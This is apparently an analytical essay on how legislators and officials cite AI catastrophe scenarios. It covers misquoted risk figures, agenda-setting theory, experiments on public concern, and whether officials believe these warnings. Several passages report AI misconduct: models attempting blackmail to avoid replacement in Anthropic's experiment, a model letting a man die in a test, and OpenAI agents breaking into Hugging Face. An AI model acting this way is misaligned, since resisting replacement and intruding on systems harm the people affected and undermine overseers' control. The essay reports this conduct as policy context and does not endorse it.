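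Amodei's other estimates are no more precise. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) the risk was "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In September 2025 an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Unless he was speaking loosely, extinction can be only part of the 25%, because the two figures add up to 100% and the 25% therefore has to cover every future that is not a great success.

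Others made the same mistake as Fairfax. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), an article on a conservative website, turned the October 2023 remark into a one-in-four chance of destroying humans, using only the top of the range. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", although Amodei had not used those words. Fairfax kept the whole range, but it was an old figure, and Amodei's latest one was at the top of it. His version therefore put the probability too low and described the outcome too strongly.

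He could have made the same point accurately by citing Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His general argument therefore still holds, but he presented the figure as a company head's admission that the industry's products might kill everyone, and Amodei's estimate does not go that far.

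### Tokuda and white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A month later, Tokuda spoke of the potential loss of "10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs", applying Amodei's unemployment range to white-collar job losses. She also credited the point to Shontel Brown, who had asked which sectors and communities were most at risk but had given no such figure.

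Tokuda's version is weaker than Amodei's forecast. American unemployment was about 4% at the time, so in a workforce of 100 people, about 96 would have jobs. Amodei's forecast means that 6 to 16 more people become unemployed. If half of the jobs are white-collar, Tokuda's version means that 5 to 10 white-collar jobs disappear, and some of the people who lose them may find other work.

This made little difference to her question of whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they rely on. She correctly described Amodei's proposed "token tax" as a small percentage of the revenue from language models. The numbers would matter more to someone deciding how large that tax should be, as would a condition she left out. Amodei had imagined 20% of people without jobs in an economy growing by 10% a year, and a country that rich could afford to support many of them.

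Later in the hearing, Ro Khanna gave no forecast figure or source, but he said that AI would affect "entry-level jobs, in particular". Five weeks after the hearing, Fortune (2025) left out the entry-level qualification, writing that Amodei had predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs. That is a much bigger claim, because most white-collar workers are not in entry-level posts.

Tokuda also left out the forecast's dates. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). This does not refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until May 2030, but someone who had heard only Tokuda's version could not tell whether the forecast had failed or still had years to run.

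### The bunker

Raja Krishnamoorthi told the same hearing that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". (The transcript has "chief scientists", which may be the stenographer's mistake.) The quotation is accurate. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that Ilya Sutskever said this to his team in 2023. Krishnamoorthi correctly said that the report had appeared the previous month, but he didn't mention that the remark was two years old or that Sutskever had since left the company.

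Krishnamoorthi also left out the reason for the bunker. Sutskever thought his researchers would need protection because governments around the world would want such a powerful technology. Krishnamoorthi had just shown a film clip of people fighting an army of machines, so the audience would naturally have assumed that the bunker was for hiding from AI. The real reason was more relevant to the committee's subject, which was competition with China.

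Minutes later the witness Mark Beall, referring to Krishnamoorthi's remark, said that the "architects of these systems" "are purchasing remote bunkers". This changed one scientist's plan into purchases by several people. Hetzner and Ivanova do not report that OpenAI ever built the bunker, and Sutskever had told his colleagues that going into it would be optional. In the book passage reposted by Slashdot, a researcher interrupts Sutskever to ask "the bunker?", so at least one person in the room had apparently never heard of it. Beall may also have been thinking of other technology executives, some of whom own shelters, but he named none.

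This change matters more than Tokuda's because Beall was using the bunkers as evidence that people might lose control of AI. A shelter from governments that want to seize AGI is poor evidence of that, though it has some relevance. A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture", so Sutskever may have expected more than governments trying to seize it.

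### The blackmail experiment

Neal Dunn made several small mistakes in describing Anthropic's blackmail test. He first called the model "ChatGPT 4, Claude", mixing up the products of two companies. He said it had tried to avoid being switched off "despite clear instructions to the contrary", but Jack Clark of Anthropic mentioned no such instructions when he described the test to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Dunn also left out that the model attempted blackmail only in some scenarios.

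Yet Dunn twice called it an experiment, which is the most important condition, and Clark had explained most of the other conditions in his opening statement that morning. Dunn's version was too mild in one respect, because Clark had said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly and Dunn talked about only one.

Krishnamoorthi's questioning removed the conditions. When he raised the test in which a model let a man die, Clark said that models "sometimes" act like this. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark agreed. A member with five minutes has good reason to want a one-word answer, but "yes" could describe a model that does something once in a hundred tests or one that always does it.

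Goldsmith's account of the blackmail test went further than Dunn's. Both said it was an experiment, but Goldsmith told the Lords it was "a glimpse of what losing control looks like". Nobody had lost control of the model, and Clark had said that the behaviour had not yet appeared in the real world. The test is worrying evidence that a model might try to resist replacement, but to support his description Goldsmith needed evidence that it could succeed.

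According to Hansard, Lord Clement-Jones said that "AI systems and experiments have chosen their own preservation over human safety". He almost certainly said or meant "in experiments". With "and" in place of "in", the sentence could refer to real people who came to harm.

### Warnings that officials soften or misdescribe

Within the same hour, peers and a minister changed MI5 chief Ken McCallum's heavily qualified AI warning in opposite directions. Fairfax left out the words "potential future", and Baroness Harding then said McCallum had expressed "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control.

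Leong, replying for the government, was right that McCallum had not offered science fiction, but he left out the part about systems evading human control. He said only that AI must work "on a scale and at a speed within human control", although Fairfax's question centred on the possibility that it might not. This omission weakened the argument more than Fairfax's did, because it made the question much easier to answer with a list of institutions and research grants.

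When President Trump made his promise about marching robots, he was answering a claim that Amodei had not made. Lord Markham likewise attacked a unilateral moratorium in answer to a claim that Lord Hunt had not made.

Campaigners complain about this too. Joseph Miller, the British director of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, responded to Britain's technology secretary by saying that "no serious advocate" wanted the country to shut down its AI industry unilaterally. His reply implies that she had said they did, though an opponent's reply is weak evidence of what a minister said. Fairfax did ask Britain to act alone, by preventing the development of superintelligence at home whether or not other countries did the same, but that is a far smaller demand than closing an industry.

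## Does citing a scenario change attention or policy?

Citing an AI scenario could change what the public worries about, what legislators spend their time on, or what becomes law. In experiments, people who read about extinction from AI rated it a slightly greater danger and showed no consistent drop in concern about present harms. The evidence on legislators is thinner. Most of the warnings that politicians cited between 2023 and early 2026 were followed by new institutes, studies or declarations, or by no action. Since July 2026, members of Congress have had real incidents to cite.

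Public citation, attention and policy change do not always occur together. Officials who expected AI to become far more capable helped bring in the 2022 chip export controls but did not cite that expectation in public. The extinction statement got worldwide news coverage, but Congress has passed no law on extinction from AI.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how attention turns into policy in a 1984 book on the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain, he described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another:

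- Problems: policymakers notice only a few of the many things they could worry about, often after a dramatic event.
- Policies: researchers, officials and interest groups develop proposals, sometimes for years.
- Politics: elections, changes of government and the public mood affect whether anyone in power wants to act.

Major change happens only when all three come together during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can shift in days, but specialists need much longer to make a proposal technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. People with a favourite proposal therefore prepare it in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

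On this account, a vivid scenario with no proposal attached will probably get attention only briefly. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. A scenario can also help people promote proposals that had a different purpose. After citing the extinction statement, Ursula von der Leyen asked for the adoption of the AI Act, which had been proposed before the statement was published.

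Later scholars pointed out that many problems reach the agenda without producing a law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a revised model with two windows. Politicians commit to doing something in the "agenda window", then bargain over whether to adopt a particular measure in the "decision window". A frightening scenario may help to get the commitment, but party numbers and vetoes matter more in the bargaining.

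Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. A scholar can say the window was open if a bill passes, or that one of the streams was missing if it fails. Still, the account is a useful reminder that other conditions also had to be in place when a warning seemed to work.

### Does talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would draw lawmakers away from biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said advocates seemed to get only "one shot" before Congress lost interest, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. If so,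 Congress could pass a law on extinction risk and then lose interest before passing one on bias.

Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for the think tank RAND, replied that the "analytic community" could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Analysts may be able to do both, since there are many of them and they can specialise. But Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where a committee that spends a morning on bioweapons has less time for issues such as hiring software.

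Congress has returned to AI every year since 2023, so it has had more than one chance to legislate on it. Chueri and Törnberg found that speeches about AI were becoming more common across national parliaments. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Warnings about extinction did not prevent that law, although they might have delayed others.

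The topics of the best-known meetings are also evidence against the charge that doomsday scenarios distract legislators from present harms. Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine forums to such scenarios. Of the six Senate hearings on AI oversight that Leach studied, one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. Leach thinks promises of enormous future benefits, rather than doomsday scenarios, pushed present harms aside by making them seem worth accepting. If Leach is right, hopeful scenarios can distract legislators too.

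State governments provide a rough comparison, because their AI committees hardly discussed catastrophe. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 state committee reports they could find, most published between 2023 and 2025. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, a risk that appears in 48% of the research documents they used for comparison. Discrimination came up in 61% of the committee reports.

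Yet the state committees discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and wrote much more about benefits. They didn't discuss extinction, so that can't have caused the imbalance. Migineishvili and colleagues point to industry's large role. In New Jersey, for instance, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. Congress may work differently, but these reports show that legislators can neglect present harms even when they aren't discussing doomsday scenarios.

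### The experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether these narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They preregistered their hypotheses and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

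Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

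The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, because when many are tested, a few will look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
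| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about 7% of the scale. Only one result in the table supports Raji's side, a 0.42-point drop in the rated impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

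There is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people forget about bias or job losses. The evidence is weaker for years of repeated coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards.

Warning of extinction may also be a weak way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than warnings of extinction do. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to take AI risks more seriously, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of extinction warnings.

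### Why a legislature may react differently

Because time is limited, people who become more worried about one risk may spend less time on another, even if it worries them as much as before. Suppose a legislator rates her concern about bias at 9 and about extinction at 3, and divides ten hours of work on AI in proportion. Bias gets 7.5 hours. After a briefing, her concern about extinction rises to 7 while her concern about bias stays at 9. Bias now gets only 5.6 hours, but researchers who surveyed only her level of concern would find no sign of distraction. If the briefing also persuades her to spend 16 hours on AI, however, bias gets nine hours, more than before.

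Hoes and Gilardi measured how concerned people were about an issue, not how much time they spent on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, likewise concludes that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Is technology governance changing* (2024), Daniel Schiff's study of AI on the US policy agenda, found that public discussion of AI influenced policymakers' attention only when it was about economics, not ethics. If discussion of extinction works like discussion of ethics, frightening voters may do little to change what Congress talks about.

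Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff also tested legislators directly. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some offices received a story, others expert information, and a control group only a description of the think tank. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

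*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* measured legislators' engagement with emails by counting clicks on links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. The paper reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group and expert information raised it by 28%, so the two worked about equally well. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about economic competition, which counts against the idea that legislators will only listen to a dramatic story about national rivalry.

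These percentages are relative increases. If three in every hundred control offices had clicked, a 34% increase would bring that to about four. A click also may not change how a legislator votes, and none of the stories described was about extinction.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments on whether lobbying changes what legislators do. In one, a citizen advocate and a legislative staff member gave the same briefings on veterans' bills to randomly chosen members of a Southern state's lower house. Members sponsored 16.3% of the bills when nobody briefed them, 13.5% when the advocate did, and 26.7% when the staff member did. Adjusting for chance differences in the bills reduced the staff member's apparent effect to about four percentage points. In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists asked legislators in a Northern state to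 tweet in support of education programmes, and the lobbyists' research reports made no measurable difference.

If the same is true of AI policy, a fellow inside a senator's office might influence the senator more than a campaign group with the same facts. But the staff member in the experiment was nonpartisan and worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus, whereas an outside foundation may pay a fellow's salary. The bills were also routine, and a legislator may react more strongly to a first briefing on whether AI might kill everyone than to yet another on veterans' taxes.

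### What followed the warnings

The table compares seven episodes in which politicians or their advisers used a warning of catastrophe.

| Episode | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu's nuclear bill, spring 2023 | A weaker statement of policy in the defence act for 2025 | The Pentagon already had a similar policy, and Congress passes a defence act every year |
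| Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | The AI Act became law in 2024 | The Commission had proposed it in 2021 |
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | The AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley Declaration, but no law | Sunak already had an AI taskforce and wanted Britain to lead |
| Schumer's doomsday forum, December 2023 | A roadmap that left most of the risks to committees | The roadmap also drew on eight other forums |
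| Gladstone's report to the State Department, March 2024 | No ban on training large models | A ban had little political support, and a new president took office in 2025 |
| California's bill SB 1047, 2024 | The governor vetoed it, and the state passed a milder law in 2025 | Its sponsor tried again, and Congress had not acted |
| Lord Fairfax's and Lord Hunt's debates, January 2026 | No change in government policy | Such debates end without a vote |

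Kingdon's account fits most of these cases. Rishi Sunak had a taskforce that could become an institute, and as prime minister he could set up the institute without a vote in Parliament. Schumer had senators' attention and allies in both parties, but no bill. Gladstone had a detailed proposal that hardly anyone in power wanted. Ed Markey could attach his proposal to the annual defence act.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes SB 1047 as aimed largely at existential risks. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models prepare to shut them down, and let the state sue if a model caused a disaster. A weaker version passed in 2025, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This is the clearest case here of a catastrophe warning leading to binding rules, though the rules are much weaker than the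 warning would suggest.

None of these episodes proves that citing a scenario changed attention or policy. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have led to both the warnings and the policies, since it made researchers more worried about AI and gave politicians a reason to be seen acting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument against critics who blame talk of extinction for the rise in AI investment. The British government announced its taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, so Sunak might well have created some kind of testing body without the statement.

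People who cite the same scenario may still support different policies. The Trump administration and David Feith both used the race narrative, but they drew opposite conclusions about selling chips to China.

### When incidents compete with scenarios

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians who wanted to regulate AI could cite a real incident as well as forecasts. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) and *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) both presented Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill as following an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Lieu also said the bill was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The attack had not caused a catastrophe, so he still needed a scenario to justify letting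 the government switch models off.

Other senators used the incident to support a different remedy. Josh Hawley said that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 1 October 2026). He and Dick Durbin had introduced a bill on liability for AI products a year earlier, so he seems to have applied an existing proposal to a new problem. Liability lets victims recover their losses and gives companies a reason to be careful. It would be of little use after a disaster that left no working courts, which is why people who fear losing control of AI usually want the power to stop a model before it causes harm.

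Unlike a scenario, an incident also gives legislators a real event to investigate, and they can ask the company involved for records of it. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

But warnings still mattered. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. According to IAPP, people familiar with the talks said the bill was largely motivated by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had left over fears that AI was getting out of control. The resignation was also a warning about the future, but it is harder to dismiss as marketing because it came from an insider who gave up a job over it.

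Signé notes that Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, found that dramatic events do not automatically create an opportunity for new policy. An opportunity is more likely if the public is already interested, the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to campaign. All three conditions were at least partly met in July 2026. ControlAI and the AI Policy Network were ready to support a kill switch, and politicians had been hearing about loss of control for three years. Kingdon thought that events have a lasting effect mainly when they reinforce a worry "already in the back of people's minds". The earlier warnings may therefore have mattered most because they prepared legislators to see the break-in as more than an ordinary hack.

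The timing fits that explanation. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill on loss of control more than two years after their first hearing with Sam Altman, while Lieu and Moran announced theirs in the same month as the break-in. But a company's software had attacked another company, so Lieu and Moran might have acted just as fast if nobody had warned of extinction.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ChinaTalk before the midterms that policymakers still did not know "what the specific policy asks should be". He expected them to wait for the results and then decide they had to act before the next election, which would create an opportunity for policy in 2027. Members of Congress have since published detailed proposals, so the lack of specifics is less of a problem. The proposals still need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature.

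## Do officials who cite AI scenarios believe them?

Politicians can promote a scenario, and even write a bill around it, without believing it. Most citations are weak evidence of belief, though a few officials have acted in ways that are easier to explain if they believe what they say. Surveys are of limited help because few ask officials whether they think people could lose control of AI.

Rishi Sunak thought loss of control over AI was very unlikely but still wanted governments to prepare for it. It therefore makes sense to define believing a scenario as thinking it likely enough to deserve action, even if an official expects it never to happen.

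### Belief, convenience and signalling

An official who believes that AI may escape human control is likely to say much the same thing to voters, donors and foreign governments, and to be willing to give something up to prevent it. Another official may already have a proposal and cite whichever scenario supports it. That official will change the scenario before changing the proposal. Officials may also cite a scenario as a signal, to show an audience where they stand, in which case their words are likely to vary with the audience.

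Researchers who study how governments use evidence have long discussed convenience as a motive. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a 1979 article by the American sociologist Carol Weiss, distinguishes seven meanings of "use". In the most familiar one, officials have a problem, consult the research and act on it. In another, they have already made up their minds and use research as ammunition. Weiss did not object to this as long as all sides had access to the research. In tactical use, the findings do not matter. A minister can announce a study, for instance, to avoid taking any other action.

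Weiss thought that research mostly influenced officials more slowly. In a 1977 article, she wrote that they use it mainly "to orient themselves to problems". Officials can therefore believe a scenario they have never cited.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes how the argument for a bill changed more than the bill did. The 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the sponsor, Representative Chaney, said the main concern was that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The head of the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business to the software, told legislators that transparency was the heart of the bill whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. The legislature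 removed the requirement that the software be free of bias and passed the rest unanimously. Chaney may have believed both arguments, but the switch is what we would expect from someone using whichever argument helped the bill pass.

The best-known account of signalling by legislators is in Mayhew's 1974 book *Congress*, which explains what members do by their wish to be re-elected. Mayhew calls the signalling "position taking". Members make statements that voters or interest groups will like, but don't have to make anything happen, because "the position itself is the political commodity". He quotes Edward Roybal, a California Democrat who sometimes gave a patriotic speech to veterans and an anti-war speech to young Chicanos on the same day. Roybal said his positions were consistent and he just approached different people differently. On controversial issues, congressional offices kept two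 form letters, one for each side, and made sure the letters didn't directly contradict each other.

Mayhew's theory explains why a member says something in public, but it doesn't show whether the member believes it, because members who believe in a danger also want to be re-elected.

### How much a citation reveals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can still learn something from cheap talk when their interests are similar to the speaker's, and that they learn less as those interests diverge. An aide's private warning to a senator is therefore usually better evidence of the aide's beliefs than the senator's speech is of the senator's.

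Signals that require a sacrifice are more informative, provided the sacrifice is harder for people who lack the quality being signalled. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that employers could learn something about applicants' ability from a degree even if the applicants had learned nothing useful, because able students find degrees easier to get. For politicians, the sacrifice might be using up a rare chance to introduce a bill, losing a donor or defying their party, which are all more worthwhile for someone who thinks the danger is real.

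Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 officials believe a scenario. Of the believers, 60% cite it and 20% take a step that requires some sacrifice. Of the others, 40% cite it and 3% take such a step.

| What the official does | Believers | Others | Probability that the official believes the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Cites the scenario | 180 | 280 | 39% |
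| Takes a costly step | 60 | 21 | 74% |

Citing the scenario raises the probability that an official believes it by only nine percentage points, because so many officials who don't believe it also cite it. Few of these nonbelievers take the step that requires a sacrifice, so taking that step raises the probability to 74%.

Silence is not very informative either. Of the 540 officials who don't cite the scenario, 120 (22%) believe it, as do 26% of the 919 who take no costly step. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk before the 2026 midterms that many policymakers in both parties "are still hiding" because they don't know where political opinion is heading. Some of those policymakers may believe the scenario.

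Ten citations by the same senator may all come from a single set of talking points, in which case they are little better evidence of belief than one. Treating them as ten separate pieces of evidence could mislead, because it would raise the probability that the senator believes the scenario from 30% to 96%.

A citation is stronger evidence of belief when it is awkward for the speaker. Suppose a scenario undermines a policy the speaker supports, so that only 30% of officials who believe the scenario and 5% of those who don't would mention it. A citation would then raise the probability that the speaker believes it to 72%, almost as much as the step that requires a sacrifice does.

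Political harm to an official is evidence of belief only if the official expected it. Mayhew cites research on House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's 1964 presidential candidate. Their share of the vote fell significantly further that year than that of colleagues who had not signed. But Mayhew notes that the signers seem to have thought the association with Goldwater would help them, so their losses are not proof of courage.

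### Schumer, Romney and Krishnamoorthi

Chuck Schumer asked 17 experts for their p(doom) but would not give reporters his own. His refusal is almost no evidence of what he believed, because a senator with a high number would expect alarming headlines, and one with a number near zero would expect opponents to bring it up after the next accident. If both are equally likely to refuse, the refusal should not change our estimate of what he believed. Mayhew thought that division or uncertainty among voters "calls for waffling", so he would have expected Schumer to refuse in either case.

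Schumer's question is better evidence. He asked it behind closed doors, so he was probably not trying to impress voters. He seems to have been curious, which suggests that he took the danger seriously but had not made up his mind. After a second forum that afternoon, he called for "robust investments" in AI for defence, according to Axios. That fits the race narrative better than a fear of doom, but many officials accept some of both.

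Six days before the September 2023 hearing that underscored his fright about AI, Mitt Romney had announced that he would not run for re-election, so the main motive Mayhew describes, winning re-election, hardly applied to him. In April 2024 he and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models, and that December, weeks before he left the Senate, he and several colleagues introduced a bill on the subject. He had little time left in office and many other things to do, so this work suggests that he was sincere, but mainly about people using AI for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber-attacks, since those were the dangers the proposal addressed.

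Romney has had no voters or Senate staff since he left the Senate in January 2025, so a warning about AI that he gave as a private citizen would be better evidence of his own opinion than anything he read out at a hearing. His silence would be only weak evidence of disbelief, because fewer people ask former senators about AI.

Raja Krishnamoorthi gave up nothing by showing a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing about competition with China. But the scenario did not especially suit that topic, because machines that attack everyone are a reason to worry about American AI as well. This is slight evidence that he believed it. However, he had announced in May 2025, the month before the hearing, that he was running for the Senate, and a film clip is a good way for a candidate to get noticed. Introducing the text of his AGI Safety Act would be better evidence that he cared about the danger.

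### Vance and Trump

JD Vance was dismissive of safety worries in Paris but less so three months later, when he told Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". He seems to have tailored his words to each audience, but he may also have learned something from "AI 2027", which came out between the two occasions.

Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* argues that Vance, a former venture capitalist, was signalling in the interview too, showing solidarity with technologists who fear that anxious voters will push politicians into regulating AI. It cites his answer about jobs as evidence. When Douthat asked how people would cope with feeling obsolete, Vance replied that technology usually makes workers more productive, and that there are more bank tellers now than before the cash machine. (The number of tellers has fallen by about half since 2007.) The newsletter says he would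 ridicule anyone who defended free trade by saying it raises productivity.

That is a useful test, because someone who accepts an argument on one subject but dismisses it on another probably chose it for its conclusion. However, it concerns jobs rather than loss of control. Vance replied that he did not know whether the United States could pause AI. That answer would neither reassure technologists nor satisfy people who want a pause, so it is hard to see whom he was trying to please. He probably took the scenario seriously enough to be unsure.

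The same tests apply to officials who reject a scenario. President Trump called the warnings of September 2026 a hoax, but he had allowed for guardrails the day before, and two weeks later he agreed to outside reviews of AI companies' technology. If he really believed the warnings were a hoax, he should have said so consistently and seen no need for safeguards. The word was probably a signal to his supporters and to investors. He was much more consistent in refusing to slow down, so that refusal is a better guide to what he believes.

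### Signatures and bills

Signing ControlAI's statement was fairly low-risk for a British politician, because its wording leaves room for doubt about extinction. It was riskier for the early signatories than for those who joined once 100 colleagues had signed.

Peers don't face the voters, so they don't need to take positions to keep their seats. This makes Mayhew's explanation less likely for them. But they also risk less by signing, and they may still want to please a colleague who asked or to get into the newspapers. A peer's signature is therefore not clearly better evidence of belief than an MP's.

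The signatories' later actions are better evidence of what they believe. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, backed the amendment on emergency shutdown powers. Two of them, John McDonnell on the left of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne on the right of the Conservatives, had also signed ControlAI's statement. The two agree on very little else, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain their support.

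Alex Sobel went further by introducing a bill against superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drew up the bill, which had little chance of becoming law. Sobel therefore had little drafting to do and was unlikely to have to defend the effects of a ban. Unlike most of his colleagues, he still put his name to a demand that his own party's government rejected.

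In Washington, the same step can be politically riskier for one member of Congress than for another. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, risked little by publishing the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican who joined them, was asking for strict rules two months after President Trump, the leader of her own party, had called the warnings a hoax. Trump had since said that he did not mind guardrails, so she risked less than she would have in September. All three could also attract hostile advertising from opponents of strict rules, such as Leading the Future. Maloy's support is among the better evidence that an official believes the warnings, though she might also think that Utah's voters want such a law.

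### When somebody else wrote the words

A citation is even weaker evidence of what the speaker believes if someone else chose it. According to Westminster Brief, an MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked a colleague, two people from PauseAI, and the writer of the book *Driven to Extinction* for helping to prepare for it. If the MP's speech cited extinction, the helpers' beliefs would explain the citation at least as well as the MP's own.

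The invented figures can show how large the effect is. Suppose aides write half of all speeches and include the scenario in 50% of those, whatever the speaker believes. Officials write the other half themselves and cite the scenario at the original rates. Overall, 55% of believers and 45% of others cite it, and a citation raises the probability that an official believes the scenario from 30% to only 34%.

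Speakers are still partly responsible for what they read out. They can cross out a line they find absurd, and they usually choose their own aides. A staff-written warning therefore shows that the speaker was willing to say it in public. It may also show what the office wants people to hear, which matters for predicting a vote.

Unscripted remarks are better evidence of what officials believe than prepared ones. When Neal Dunn told Anthropic's Jack Clark that he was not much reassured, he was responding to an answer his aides could not have known in advance. At the low-profile House roundtable of April 2026, Maxwell Frost said that he had no faith in Congress to "put the common sense guardrails in place", according to the news report posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. The remark does not sound prepared, but a reporter was in the room and criticizing Congress rarely displeases voters, so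 Frost may have been speaking for the public's benefit.

### Why the motives can coexist

At the June 2025 hearing, Ritchie Torres brought up the race to superintelligence and then turned to tax credits for clean energy. He may believe the race is real, find it useful for defending the credits, and want to look serious about technology, all at once. Nothing he said there rules out any of these.

A convenient motive does not prove insincerity, though people often treat it as proof. If a scenario is so useful that every official would cite it, a citation is no evidence of whether the official believes it, and the probability of belief goes back to 30%, not to zero. Deborah Raji and other critics still have good reason to discount warnings from people who benefit from them.

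Psychologists have found since the 1950s that people who argue for a position, even one they did not choose, sometimes come to agree with it. A senator who starts by reading out an aide's warning may believe it by the fifth hearing. Officials who believe a scenario may also give a different reason for a policy in public, as the Biden administration did for its 2022 chip controls.

Scholars have had the same difficulty with other kinds of evidence. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls the "use" of science elusive, because people see it differently depending on their perspective and the institution they study. AI scenarios are harder still, because they concern events that have not happened, so officials cannot simply check whether they are true.

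### What officials say in surveys

Officials have much less reason to signal in a confidential survey, but few surveys have asked them about these scenarios. The closest is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners on how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% answered 10% or more. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so news of the attack cannot explain these answers.

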